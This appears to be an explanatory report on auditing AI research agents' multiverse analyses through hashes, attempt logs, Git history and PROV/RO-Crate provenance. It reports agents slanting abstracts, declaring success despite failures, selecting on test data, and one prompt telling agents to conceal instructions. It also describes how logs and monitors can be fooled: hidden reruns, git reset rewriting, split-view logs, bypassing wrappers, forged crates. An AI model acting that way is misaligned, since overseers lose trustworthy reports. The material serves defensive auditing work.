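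The agent committed each plan to version control before the experiments that used it. It also produced a SHA-256 list of its files and a single command that regenerates the reported numbers, tables and figures. A second agent, based on a model from a different company, ran that command on a copy, checked that the plans preceded the results, and reviewed the first draft. The second agent reproduced the reported numbers in all five runs. In one run, the regenerated paper was byte-for-byte identical to the submitted one.

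The problems were in which results the drafts presented. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. Another reported an improvement without applying a rule that the agent had written before seeing the results. Planned control tests had produced changes just as large as the supposed improvement, and after the review the agent wrote that the improvement "was not established". The agent had instructions to submit negative results as they were, so the slant cannot be blamed on a user who wanted a positive answer. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that an agent may underreport planned analyses without being asked to, and that a reviewer with the plan can notice.

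Fujimura also preregistered the evaluation as a whole, with a hash of every system file and a rule that all five planned runs would count but an earlier pilot would not. After seeing the results of three runs, Fujimura changed the plan to include the pilot and cancelled the last run. The paper reports this as a deviation and says that the pilot used the same system, which a comparison with the frozen files confirmed. That comparison doesn't show whether a pilot with a known result should count.

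The dates are the weakest part of this record. The paper names no outside registry or timestamping service. Git takes commit dates from the computer's clock, and whoever controls the repository can rewrite its history. The agents' timekeeping was also unreliable. In three runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds, so Fujimura took all times from the records of a separate management agent. These dates are reasonable evidence if everyone involved is honest, but a reader who suspects the agent or its user would want a timestamp from an independent party.

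### Looking at the data before the declaration

Even a perfect timestamp shows only that the declaration existed by a certain time, not that the agent had no results by then. Suppose the agent privately runs all 144 branches on Monday and sees that the significant results are concentrated in the Poisson models for 6, 12 and 24 months. On Tuesday it declares only those 36 branches and obtains a timestamp. On Wednesday it runs them again and reports 20 significant results out of 36, or 56%. Every hash matches, the report includes every declared branch, and the declaration is older than the official results.

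Timestamping the results does not show that they were produced after a given time, because a timestamp proves only that they existed by the time it was issued. Showing that they are no older than a given date requires something nobody could have known earlier, such as a random number that a public service publishes on Wednesday morning. If the agent has to use that number as the seed, the reported shuffles cannot have been run before Wednesday. But the agent could have run the same branches with a different seed on Monday and learned nearly as much.

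Careful researchers record what they saw before and during their experiments. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), a paper on testing models that predict the effects of actions, logged every access to real outcome data and set a one-time marker before each access. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) discloses that the software briefly displayed part of the results by accident after the researchers had hashed their analysis plan. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* reports that a small pilot ran 58 seconds before the researchers fixed the file hashes for its first experiments. In all three cases, readers know about the access because the researchers recorded or disclosed it, and the hashes alone would not have revealed it.

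### Invented outputs and harmless differences

A hash also can't show that the output came from the code. If the agent hashes a file of invented p-values and lists that hash next to the genuine ones for the data and the script, each hash will match its file. Linking log entries by their hashes doesn't solve this, since the agent can link invented entries too. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, make a similar objection to preregistration, which commits researchers to a plan but does not tie the reported numbers to a run. They want an independent service to sign a record of the run.

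Conversely, a hash mismatch can be harmless. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) comes with two lists of hashes because removing the authors' names for anonymous review changed the files. In *PEN-STACK* (2026), a paper on software tools for AI agents in genome writing, 116 of 120 locked files match their current versions, and the other four belong to a plan that the authors had replaced. Files that contain their creation date, as many PDFs do, get a new hash each time a program generates them. A mismatch shows only that something differs, so the agent has to keep both versions for comparison.

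Converting files to a standard form before hashing, for example by sorting the rows and removing dates, can avoid false alarms, but it can also hide harmless-looking differences that affect the result. In a branch that gets its p-value from random shuffles, the seed determines which row positions the software swaps. If the agent reorders the districts in the file, the same seed gives different shuffles and a different p-value. The agent can commit to one seed, try five row orders and keep the lowest p-value, which raises the chance of a significant result as much as trying five seeds.

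Sorting the rows before hashing would hide this trick, because all five files would have the same hash. The agent should commit in advance to the hash of the exact file its code will read, with the rows in their final order. It can also publish a hash of the sorted rows to show that two files contain the same data.

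## Logging every attempt, including failures and reruns

Content hashes identify the files behind a result, but they don't show how many times the agent ran the code to get it. If the agent runs a branch five times, keeps the fifth output and deletes the other four, the hashed data, script, seed and output are as consistent with each other as they would be after a single run. Fixing the seed in advance doesn't always prevent this, because a hosted language model or a graphics processor can return different results for the same seed. To detect reruns, a reader needs a log of every attempt, written during the work.

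### How much an agent can gain from reruns

If a branch tests an effect that doesn't exist, one run has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. With five independent runs, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23

or 23%. Ten runs give 40%, and with 14 the chance passes one half. If the street lighting in the example had no effect at all, running each of the 144 branches once would give about 7 significant results on average. Keeping the best of five independent runs would give about 33, which is more than the 30 in the example.

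This calculation assumes that every run produces an independent p-value. Retraining a model comes close to this because a neural network usually starts from random weights and sees its training examples in random order. Two trainings on the same data can therefore produce models with noticeably different scores. But the models share their training and test data, so their results are correlated. If the test statistics of any two runs have a correlation of one half, the best of five gives a false positive in about 17% of cases (for a one-sided test with normally distributed statistics).

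A new seed for a bootstrap changes much less. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many random samples from the rows of one dataset. A new seed draws different samples from the same dataset, so the p-value stays close to the one that unlimited samples would give. The same is true of the 500 random shuffles in the lighting study. Averaged over all branches without a real effect, keeping the lowest of five such p-values raises the false-positive rate from 5% to only about 6%. The increase is concentrated in branches near the threshold, such as the earlier example at 0.06. Using 10,000 shuffles per run removes most of this increase, bringing the average rate down to about 5.3%. An ordinary linear regression with no random step gives the same answer every time.

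A log lets readers allow for reruns, though it doesn't prevent them. For example, if 0.04 is the lowest of five independent p-values, chance alone would produce a value that low 18% of the time.

Some research agents select among their own results by design. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning studies, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both score candidate studies to decide which one to develop or report. The researchers took 20 projects with five candidates each, ranked by their results on training and validation data. Results on the test data, which should be used only for a final check, followed the same ranking. The researchers then reversed the order of the test results and changed nothing else, so a system that ignored the test data would have kept choosing the same candidates.

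Neither system did. Agent Laboratory picked the top-ranked candidate in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it. The AI Scientist v2's share fell from 82% to 31.5%. In 49% of trials after the reversal, it picked the lowest-ranked candidate, which had the best test result and which it had never picked before. Nobody had asked either system for a positive finding. The experiment measured choices between doctored candidates, so it doesn't show how much these systems inflate the results in their papers.

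### What to record for each attempt

The recorder is the person, program or machine that writes the log. It should make two entries per attempt, one before the code starts and one when it ends.

| Field | Content | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 1, 2, 3 and so on through the whole log | Missing entries |
| Branch and attempt | Branch identifier, "attempt 2" | Reruns |
| Event and time | Start or end, by the recorder's clock | Attempts that began but never finished |
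| Reason | First attempt, repeat after a crash, or repeat after a correction | Repeats without a good reason |
| Inputs | Seed; hashes of the data, code, options and software environment | Changes between attempts |
| Technical status (end only) | Finished, crashed, timed out or stopped, with any error message | Attempts that someone killed |
| Statistical outcome (end only) | The estimate, or the warning that makes it unusable | Unusable results that the report shows as estimates |
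| Output (end only) | Hash of the output file | Later edits to the result |
| Previous entry | Hash of the entry before this one | Edits and deletions in the log |

The start entry matters most, because an agent that writes its log only afterward can leave out the attempts it dislikes. *LoopTitan* (2026), a machine-learning project by researchers and AI agents, creates a record of each run before the run joins the queue for a processor. If the run stops before finishing, the record remains without a result.

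The log needs separate fields for technical status and statistical outcome. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents on particle physics, separates them so that readers can tell an infrastructure failure from a scientific one. In the lighting study, a Poisson model that doesn't converge has technically finished, and rerunning it on the same data would be pointless, but a branch interrupted by a power cut is worth rerunning. If both were logged only as "failed", readers couldn't tell which reruns were justified.

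Branches that call a language model, for instance to classify accident reports, need extra log fields. *LLM-IDEA* (2026), which describes an AI agent that designs experiments, logs the model version, a hash of the prompt and the provider's identifier for each request. The identifier helps because the provider may hold a matching record that the agent cannot edit. Some services change the model behind a name, so the logging system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records both the model the researcher requested and the model the provider reported using.

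The recorder should also keep the outputs of discarded and failed attempts. Otherwise the reader knows that a branch ran five times but not what the other four results were. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that infer scientific laws from data, keeps the agent's raw response even when a run fails, because losing the difficult runs can inflate a benchmark's scores. Lost runs can make a multiverse's results look better in the same way. *XScientist* (2026), a protocol for long AI research projects, also keeps failed experiments and records negative outcomes explicitly in its history.

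### Linking the entries with hashes

An ordinary log file is easy to edit. A hash chain makes many edits visible, because each entry's hash covers its sequence number, its content and the hash of the entry before it:

hash(n) = SHA-256(n ‖ hash(n − 1) ‖ content of entry n)

Suppose five attempts at one branch occupy entries 113 to 122, and the agent wants to show only the fifth. If it deletes entries 113 to 120, the numbering jumps from 112 to 121, and entry 121 refers to the hash of a missing entry. The agent can repair both problems in a fraction of a second by renumbering the remaining entries and recomputing their hashes. The new chain is internally consistent, so an outside party can detect the deletion only if it already holds a hash from the old chain.

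| Change to the log | Do sequence numbers reveal it? | Does the chain of hashes? | Does a hash held outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing one entry | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deleting entries from the middle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cutting off the last entries | No | No | Yes |
| Rewriting the whole log with new numbers and hashes | No | No | Yes |
| Showing different logs to two readers | No | No | Only if both check against the same hash |

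*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tests the author's own Python library for such chains. In each of 2,000 trials, a program edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an event in a fresh log, and the check detected every change. Nakrani points out that this follows from the construction, so the trials mainly confirm that the code works. They did not separately test cutting off the end of a log. The check as the paper describes it would miss this, because every remaining entry still matches the one before it. Nakrani also acknowledges that someone who controls the storage can recompute the whole chain, and leaves external anchoring to future work.

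A hash held outside the agent's control protects only the entries written before it. If the agent sends just one hash, at the end of the project, it can rewrite any entry until then. The recorder should therefore log the declared set as the first entry and send a hash before any branch runs. It should then send another hash every few minutes or after every entry, so that the agent can rewrite only the entries added since the last one.

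To check a later version of the log, the reader recomputes the chain up to the entry whose hash the outside party holds and compares the two hashes. If they match, the log has only grown since then. For large logs, the Certificate Transparency standard defines a *consistency proof*, a short list of hashes showing that an earlier Merkle tree forms the beginning of the current one, so the reader doesn't need all the entries. A multiverse log is rarely large enough to need this. AuditWeave checked a chain of 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds on a single processor core, and the lighting study needs only 288 entries if every branch runs once.

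Showing different logs to different readers, known as a *split view*, is harder to detect. The agent could keep two logs from the start, one with all five attempts and one with a single attempt, and send the hashes of both to an outside service. A referee and a journalist would then see different logs, each matching a hash the service holds. A public registry helps, as it does with several declarations for one study, as long as it keeps a single series of hashes under the study's name. Readers can also compare the latest hash each has seen, in case the registry itself is dishonest.

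### Whether a Git branch is append-only

Many research agents keep their history in Git, where a branch is a line of saved versions, unrelated to the branches of a multiverse. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent run 300 trials to find out which features of a multi-agent system predict its performance. They describe a Git branch as append-only by construction. If that were right, committing every attempt to Git would be enough to keep a complete log.

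Git commits form a hash chain, but a branch is only a name that points to the latest commit, and anyone who controls the repository can point it elsewhere. Suppose the agent commits after each of five attempts. It then copies the fourth output to another folder, runs `git reset --hard` to return to the commit before the first attempt, and commits the copied output. The branch now shows one attempt with a valid chain behind it. The five old commits stay on the disk for a while, but the branch no longer leads to them, and Git eventually deletes them.

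A Git tutorial, *Chapter 5. Lessons of History*, says that history is easy to edit and warns readers to rewrite only the part that nobody else has. A copy held by someone else serves the same purpose as a hash held outside, because it still contains the old commits. But there may be no such copy. *KAPSO* (2026), a system in which AI agents write and improve programs, gives each experiment its own Git branch and always tries to push it to another repository, but in typical deployments that repository is on the same computer. A hosting service can be set to refuse rewritten history, but then readers have to trust whoever can change the setting.

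Git also contains only what someone commits. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the repository received one commit per accepted hypothesis, and the rejected ones were recorded only in the research log and an outside tracking service. *Scientist World* (2026), an environment for testing AI scientists, avoids this problem by having the system, rather than the agent, commit after every turn and preserve every evaluation attempt as a separate repository.

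### Who writes the log

A hash chain protects entries only after the recorder has written them. Nakrani states that AuditWeave assumes honest recording and does not check whether an event happened. A log that contains a false entry or omits an attempt from the start passes every test in the table above, so the choice of recorder matters more than the cryptography.

The simplest approach is to have the agent keep the log itself. Fujimura's research agent kept an append-only record of its plans, claims and calls to language models. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had a coding agent write a log at the end of each session and told it not to delete or overwrite earlier logs. These logs helped the agent remember what it had done. But in the same project, agents declared success despite obvious failures. One agent had completed only 1% of the training steps when it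 replaced the planned method with a simpler one, which it called more efficient. An agent that misjudges its work this way will probably also misdescribe it in the log, without intending to deceive.

The program that runs the agent is a better recorder than the agent itself, because it can record each command as it is issued without relying on the agent's account. In K-Dense BYOK, the AI research assistant by Brueckner and colleagues, the application adds a line to a text file for every action, listing the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and the hashes of the files read or written. The agent has no tool for writing to this file.

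The agent may be able to edit the log, because it can run ordinary commands under the user's account and the log is a plain-text file in the project folder. Brueckner and colleagues warn that the operating system will not stop the agent from reading the user's saved credentials, and they describe no stronger protection for the log. Their paper's title includes the phrase "hash-chained lab notebook", but the description of the log mentions only hashes of files, not entries linked by hashes. Without such links and a copy stored elsewhere, edits the user made by hand could also go undetected.

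K-Dense BYOK also doesn't record what happens inside a command. An agent could write a script that runs a branch with five seeds and saves only the lowest p-value, and the log would contain one command and one output file. The script, whose hash is in the log, would still contain the loop, so a reader has to examine the code as well as count the entries. The authors acknowledge that the application doesn't yet record seeds or steps that run on remote machines. They also report that K-Dense BYOK outperformed two commercial platforms on 20 research tasks, but they ran that comparison themselves, and it scored the files each system delivered rather than the log.

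FARS, a system that produced 166 machine-learning papers in its first public deployment, splits the work further. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, argue that deviations from a plan are hard to detect afterward if the agent both runs the experiments and reports on them. A controlling program therefore gives the agent one item of the plan at a time, records progress, and checks that the required outputs exist. But the agent has full permissions within each item, and checking that outputs exist doesn't show whether they came from the first attempt or the fifth. The paper describes the resulting archive as auditable. Volunteers who reviewed 140 of the papers found recurring integrity problems, but they did not test whether the archive contains every attempt.

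NovaFabric is software built to record other agents' calls to models and tools. It seals each run with a digital signature, an outside timestamp and an entry in an append-only Merkle log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) tested it on ten scenarios in *NovaFabric*. It recorded every expected model call and every expected call to tools connected through a common standard, and it rejected all three kinds of tampering tested. However, completeness averaged only about 65% across all the types of evidence the scenarios should have produced, because the software doesn't yet capture some kinds of event. These are the developer's own measurements, and no independent party has yet tried the procedure for outside verification.

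The same paper acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, which no later check will detect. If the person filing the multiverse report holds the key, the signature adds little. A technical report from October 2026, also titled *NovaFabric*, describes a recorder that by default notes any error it runs into and lets the agent continue. That is sensible for a company that doesn't want its logging software to stop its business, but it would be risky for a multiverse, where no branch should run until the recorder has written the start entry.

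The safest arrangement is for a separate process to run the branches, under an account or on a machine that the agent can't access. The agent submits a branch identifier, and the process writes the start entry, runs the committed script, writes the end entry, and only then returns the result. Every attempt that goes through the process is therefore logged, and the agent can't edit the entries. The agent may still analyse a copy of the data elsewhere, and the person who administers the process can still change its records. Regularly sending hashes of the log to an outside party limits undetected changes to entries written since the last hash.

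### When a rerun is legitimate

Long computations crash, and a rule against all second attempts would leave a report full of gaps. LoopTitan's rule is that runs repeat only after infrastructure failures, "never because a result looks wrong". It also forbids stopping a run to save budget. The project's public record covers 12 studies over 36 days and contains 482 runs, of which 31 failed or were killed. Four rules would do the same for a multiverse:

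1. After a crash that left no result, the agent repeats the branch with the same data, code and seed, and the recorder logs the reason before the new attempt starts.
2. After a correction to the code or data, the agent reruns every branch that uses the corrected file, including those whose results it liked.
3. The agent doesn't repeat a finished attempt because of its result. If it does so anyway, the first finished attempt with the final code and data counts.
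4. The report gives the number of attempts and the reason for each repeat, and the record keeps all the outputs.

The first rule requires the same seed because an agent could otherwise watch a branch's interim output, kill the attempt when the numbers look bad, call it a crash, and try again with a new seed. With the same seed, the new attempt will usually produce the same bad numbers. Where results vary despite a fixed seed, the technical status should show who or what ended the process, and readers should be suspicious of a cluster of killed attempts.

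Suppose a power cut interrupts 10 branches of the lighting study, and the agent later corrects an error in the weather file, which 72 branches use. The log should contain 144 first attempts, 10 repeats after the power cut and 72 after the correction, for a total of 226. If it contains 240, 14 repeats still need an explanation in the report.

The second rule cannot fully correct for how people and agents look for errors. If the agent searches for bugs only when a result fails to support the hypothesis, it will fix the errors that hid a significant result and leave those that produced one. Each correction may be right, yet the results as a whole may still be biased toward significance. The report should use the log to give the number of significant results before and after each correction, so that readers can see whether the corrections tend to favor the hypothesis.

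### How much logs help an auditor

Luo and colleagues also tested whether access to logs helps an auditor find faults in AI-generated research. They looked for four faults: a poor choice of benchmark, leakage of test data into training, misuse of metrics, and selecting results after seeing them. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. When a fault was rare or absent in the AI systems' own work, the researchers inserted it by hand and changed the logs to match. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

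| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all four faults | 51% | 74% |
| Faulty projects detected | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |
| Accuracy for selection after seeing results | 54% | 70% |
| Projects with such selection detected | 32% | 67% |
| Projects without it wrongly flagged | 25% | 27% |

With only the paper, the auditor did no better than chance. Adding the logs and code doubled the detection rate for selection after seeing results, the fault closest to hidden reruns, and barely changed the rate of false alarms. This is good evidence that the extra material helps, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the logs and the code because the auditor received them together. The logs also recorded the faults truthfully, which an agent trying to hide them would not have done.

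A false-alarm rate of 27% would be a serious problem outside the experiment, where fewer projects may be faulty. If one project in ten had this fault, only about 22% of the flagged projects would have it. Luo and colleagues' auditor had to infer selection from long records of an agent's work. A structured log reduces the need for such judgments, because a short program can list every branch with more than one attempt.

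The researchers also used the logs to explain two strange results in the study. Agent Laboratory had evaluated one method on only part of the test data and another on synthetic data it had created. Neither paper disclosed this, but the researchers found the changes in the code and logs, where the system gave faster training or prototyping as its reason.

Bertran and colleagues gave an AI auditor full transcripts of 4,946 runs. It passed 3,303 of them (67%) and rejected the rest for problems such as invented results, the wrong target quantity or missing measures of uncertainty. The rejection rate ranged from 18% for runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 48% for runs by Qwen3 Coder. The auditor was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the difference may partly reflect a bias toward work that resembles its own. The 67% pass rate doesn't measure the auditor's accuracy. The experiment also had no comparison in which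 the auditor saw only the final reports, so it can't show how many of the 1,643 rejections depended on the transcripts.

Most systems that carry out research don't release the records a reader would need to count attempts. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 such systems, a few of which predate language models. They found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small, and they treat the percentages as a rough guide. A system that releases only its seeds counts toward the 38%, but seeds don't show how many times anything ran, so the share that would let a reader count attempts may be even lower.

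## Tracing each reported number to its data, code and choices

Matching each reported number to the attempt that produced it requires *provenance*, the record of which data, code and steps produced a result. A complete log of attempts isn't enough. The lighting study's log may contain a finished attempt for every branch while the published figure plots numbers from an older results file.

*Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between provenance that describes a plan and provenance that describes an execution. *Prospective* provenance describes the planned steps and the data and software that each step needs. *Retrospective* provenance records the parameter values, the tools that ran, the outputs, and whether the run succeeded. A reader of a multiverse report needs to compare the two to find planned branches that the agent skipped,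 analyses that it ran but did not declare, and branches that it ran with settings other than the planned ones.

In *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure*, Baker, Cain and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent from each of three companies plan and carry out a replication of a gene-activity study in a food-poisoning bacterium. All three agents departed from their plans to work around problems with software and data, and they left behind 26 scripts with no version history. They all recovered the study's main effects, but the choice of reference genome changed which toxins a run could detect, because one genome lacked the gene for a toxin that showed up clearly with another. Three runs are too few to estimate how often agents depart from their plans, but none of these three plans accurately described the analysis its agent ran.

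### The graph behind one point on the curve

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a general model for provenance called PROV. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) summarises PROV's three core classes. An *entity* is a piece of data, an *activity* is a process, and an *agent* is the person or software responsible for an activity. The two main relations are that an activity *used* an entity and that an entity *was generated by* an activity. Both point from a result back toward its origins.

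In the lighting study, take the point for the branch "no exclusions, log scale, traffic, linear, 12 months". Its graph needs eight statements:

```
attempt 1     used                  accidents.csv
attempt 1     used                  traffic.csv
attempt 1     used                  analysis.R
attempt 1     used                  options.json
attempt 1     was associated with   the runner
output.json   was generated by      attempt 1
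plot step     used                  output.json
curve point   was generated by      plot step
```

Reading from the bottom up, you can trace the point to its output file, then to the attempt, and then to the data, code and options. Each file's entry should include its content hash, because a name like "accidents.csv" can refer to different files over time.

Each point in the figure needs its own plot step in the record. If the record treats the whole figure as one entity made from one table, every point depends on every output, and the provenance graph can't show which output belongs to which point.

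A program can search all these graphs together using SPARQL, the standard query language for such data. This query finds points with no run behind them:

```
SELECT ?point WHERE {
  ?point a :CurvePoint .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?point   prov:wasGeneratedBy ?step .
    ?step    prov:used           ?output .
    ?output  prov:wasGeneratedBy ?attempt .
    ?attempt a :BranchAttempt . } }
```

It lists every point from which no chain leads back to an attempt. An invented result turns up here unless the agent has invented an attempt as well. The reverse query finds runs that feed no point:

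```
SELECT ?attempt WHERE {
  ?attempt a :BranchAttempt .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?output  prov:wasGeneratedBy ?attempt .
    ?step    prov:used           ?output .
    ?point   prov:wasGeneratedBy ?step .
    ?point   a :CurvePoint . } }
```

Some runs should appear in the second list. The earlier log of the lighting study had 226 attempts, including 82 repeats, and the curve has 132 points because 12 branches failed. The query returns 94 attempts. Later attempts replaced 82 of these, and the other 12 are the final attempts at the failed branches. If the agent hides 60 finished results, the query returns 154.

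### Packaging the record with Workflow Run RO-Crate

PROV provides a vocabulary, but researchers also need a way to bundle the record with the files it describes. CWLProv was an early way to do this for workflows in the Common Workflow Language (CWL), a standard for describing computational steps. It stores the workflow, its data and a PROV record of the run in one folder, and it defines levels of detail, from the workflow definition alone to notes specific to a scientific field. Leo and colleagues found only one program that wrote this format, CWL's reference software cwltool. They suspect that its requirements were too hard for other systems to meet, some of which determine their steps only while running. CWLProv's description of the plan also left out the tool definitions, so readers still had to open the original workflow file.

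*Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* (2021) announced a simpler successor, Workflow Run RO-Crate. An RO-Crate is a folder with a metadata file that lists the folder's contents and how they relate to each other, in a format that people and programs can read. For a workflow run, the folder can hold the code, inputs, outputs, settings and logs. Workflow Run RO-Crate has three levels, which its developers call profiles.

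| Profile | What it records | Use in the lighting study |
|---|---|---|
| Process Run Crate | Each program that ran, with its inputs, outputs and times | An agent runs 144 scripts by hand, without workflow software |
| Workflow Run Crate | One workflow as a whole, its parameters and their values | Each branch is a separate workflow run |
| Provenance Run Crate | Every step inside the workflow, with intermediate files | One workflow runs all the branches |

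A multiverse needs the most detailed profile if one workflow runs all its branches, because a Workflow Run Crate would record the 144 branches as a single run. The detailed profile can also record one planned step being run many times with different inputs, as happens in a multiverse. It keeps the intermediate files too, so a reader can open the data after the exclusion step and count the districts.

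Of the six workflow systems that Leo and colleagues list as writing these crates, only StreamFlow writes the detailed profile. Galaxy, COMPSs, WfExS, Sapporo and Autosubmit write the middle one. A separate tool, runcrate, converts cwltool's CWLProv records to the detailed profile. With Galaxy, an agent could run each branch as its own workflow and export 144 crates. Leo and colleagues describe that export as available once a workflow has run successfully, so the agent should check beforehand how failed branches would appear.

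Branch options fit the format well. Each decision becomes a formal parameter, and the chosen option becomes a value that points to it:

```
{"@id": "#exclude", "@type": "FormalParameter",
 "name": "districts to exclude"}

{"@id": "#exclude-3", "@type": "PropertyValue",
 "name": "districts to exclude", "value": "3",
 "exampleOfWork": {"@id": "#exclude"}}
```

The last line ties the value "3" to the decision. The record of the attempt lists this value among its inputs, so a program can compare the options each attempt used with those in its identifier. Some systems don't write this link. In the versions that Leo and colleagues describe, Sapporo doesn't connect files to parameters, and COMPSs leaves out formal parameters. They also describe no field for a declared set, so the agent should add the dated declaration to the crate as a file.

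An agent can falsify a crate because the metadata is ordinary text. It could write in 144 invented attempts, all correctly linked to invented outputs, and both queries would find nothing wrong. Protecting against this requires tamper-evident storage and a recorder that the agent doesn't control. Baker and colleagues, whose team includes Galaxy developers, rely on Galaxy's server, which records each tool run where the agent cannot edit it. Their desktop program, Orbit, checks with the server that a job has finished before letting the agent mark a step of the plan as complete. Orbit still allows some light work on the user's own machine, which the server doesn't record.

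### Prompts, responses and the agent's decisions

Ordinary workflow provenance starts when a program runs, but in a multiverse produced by an AI agent, important choices come earlier, when a language model proposes the options or decides how to repair a script. PROV-AGENT extends PROV to cover these choices by recording each model call as an activity that used a prompt and a particular model and generated a response. The response *was attributed to* the AI agent. If the agent then runs a tool because of that response, the tool run *was informed by* the model call.

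Souza and colleagues built this into Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. A programmer marks each tool with one line of code and passes model calls through a wrapper, which saves the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings. They tried it on a project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory where an agent chooses control settings for a metal 3D printer, layer by layer. Each decision feeds into the next, so one error can spread through thousands of layers. The graph lets an engineer trace a bad layer back to a prompt. The test was preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still in development, and the researchers showed that tracing is possible but did not measure how often it catches errors.

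For the lighting study, the graph could show what the agent had seen when it made a choice. Suppose the agent drops linear regression and says that the method is unsuitable for counts. If the prompt behind that decision contained the table of results, a reader knows that the agent had seen the results before it decided. The stated reason is only text that the model produced, and it may not be what determined the choice.

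Prompts can also contain instructions that a report would never mention. In their most aggressive condition, Bertran and colleagues told agents to find the strongest possible support for the hypothesis, described the exercise as a stress test, and instructed them not to mention this in the report. The saved prompt would show such an instruction. But Flowcept captures only the calls that go through its wrapper, and an agent that can write its own code can call a model without using the wrapper.

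### When the label and the code disagree

A trace can be complete even if the result is labeled incorrectly. Suppose the script for "three districts excluded" sorts the districts in the wrong order and removes the three with the fewest accidents instead of the three with the most. The graph still correctly connects the script, the data and the result. The plan and the record also agree, because the plan in a workflow system is the script itself. Only someone who compares the script with the label will notice the error.

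*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from an evaluation of The AI Scientist. The system planned to test a method with several cross-validation settings. Later edits to the code left only one in use, but its paper still described the full range. Misidentified variables also cause mismatches, and occurred in 42% of the Qwen-model runs that Bertran and colleagues' auditor rejected.

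Intermediate files make some of these errors easy to catch. A file labelled "three excluded" should have three fewer districts than the original, and the missing ones should be those with the most accidents. If the files for "none excluded" and "three excluded" have the same hash, the exclusion had no effect. A checker can also run the script on a tiny invented dataset with an obvious right answer.

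Choices that no label mentions are harder to find. R's standard regression function leaves out rows with missing values by default. If two districts have no weather data, the option "adjust for weather" also excludes them, so the 72 branches with that option analyse a different sample from the rest. Baker and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a published study of a fungus. It was unclear from the paper whether one statistical model had been fitted to all 30 samples or a separate model to each comparison. Fitting separate models gave almost the same effect sizes but 31% and 39% fewer affected genes at two of the time points. Baker and colleagues worked out that a single model had been used because each gene had the same average in every comparison in the study's spreadsheet.

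In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) tried to find such choices systematically. Their software uses a language model to identify the lines in each script that make an analytic decision, and then to look for the sentence in the report that describes each decision. A decision with no matching sentence is called *silent*. The software then groups equivalent decisions from different scripts into options, and mutually exclusive options into *forks*, without starting from a fixed list.

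They applied the software to 204 AI analyses from Bertran and colleagues' study and 19 by human teams, all of which asked whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. It found 3,946 decisions, which it grouped into 777 options and 317 forks. From the prose alone, it could recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% of those in the human ones. The prose did not mention between 7% and 9% of decisions at all, though this figure roughly doubled with a different model, and nobody has established which model was more accurate. The number of forks also varied between 281 and 317 across repeated runs on identical input, with most of the variation in rarely used forks.

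The choices found included a line of code that suppresses all warnings. In a multiverse, that line could make a model that failed to converge look successful.

Sixty percent of the most common decision points had no counterpart in the list that Bertran and colleagues had used to classify the same analyses. Balaji and colleagues also say that a third of 1,120 extracted decisions fell outside that list, and that 86% of the earlier study's reports passed its review. Bertran and colleagues' preprint of February 2026 contains neither number. It reports a pass rate of 67% overall and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that produced the 204 analyses. Balaji and colleagues also say the study has an example in which an unlisted decision changes the conclusion. The preprint has an example of the opposite, in which agents received one human team's documented method and the undocumented choices "did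 not shift the conclusion".

These discrepancies may have an innocent explanation, since Balaji and colleagues cite the journal version of July 2026 and trace the one-third figure to a data file rather than to the text. But they describe the list as having 21 slots in one place and 11 decision points in another, so it is hard to know what the 60% is a share of. The broad finding that fixed lists miss common choices seems sound because many of those choices are visible in the code, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

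It is also uncertain how much the missing choices matter. Breznau and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, tried to catalogue every decision by 73 teams and could explain less than 2.6% of the variance in their numerical results. Part of the rest may come from uncatalogued choices, or from combinations of decisions whose effects can't be separated with only 73 teams. In the football data, the method of calculating standard errors had the strongest association with whether an analysis supported the hypothesis. The lighting study gets its p-values from random shuffles instead. Whether its script shuffles whole districts or single months is the same kind of choice, but it isn't included in the study's five declared decisions.

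The report is still faithful if an unlabelled choice is the same in all 144 branches, though a critic can ask for more branches. If the choice varies, some branches do not match their labels. A program can look for such variation by comparing the scripts line by line, because scripts from one template should differ only where the declared options do. Only the template then needs a close reading. By contrast, ForkSCOPE had to read 223 separate analyses, which cost $804 in model calls.

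### Linking claims to evidence

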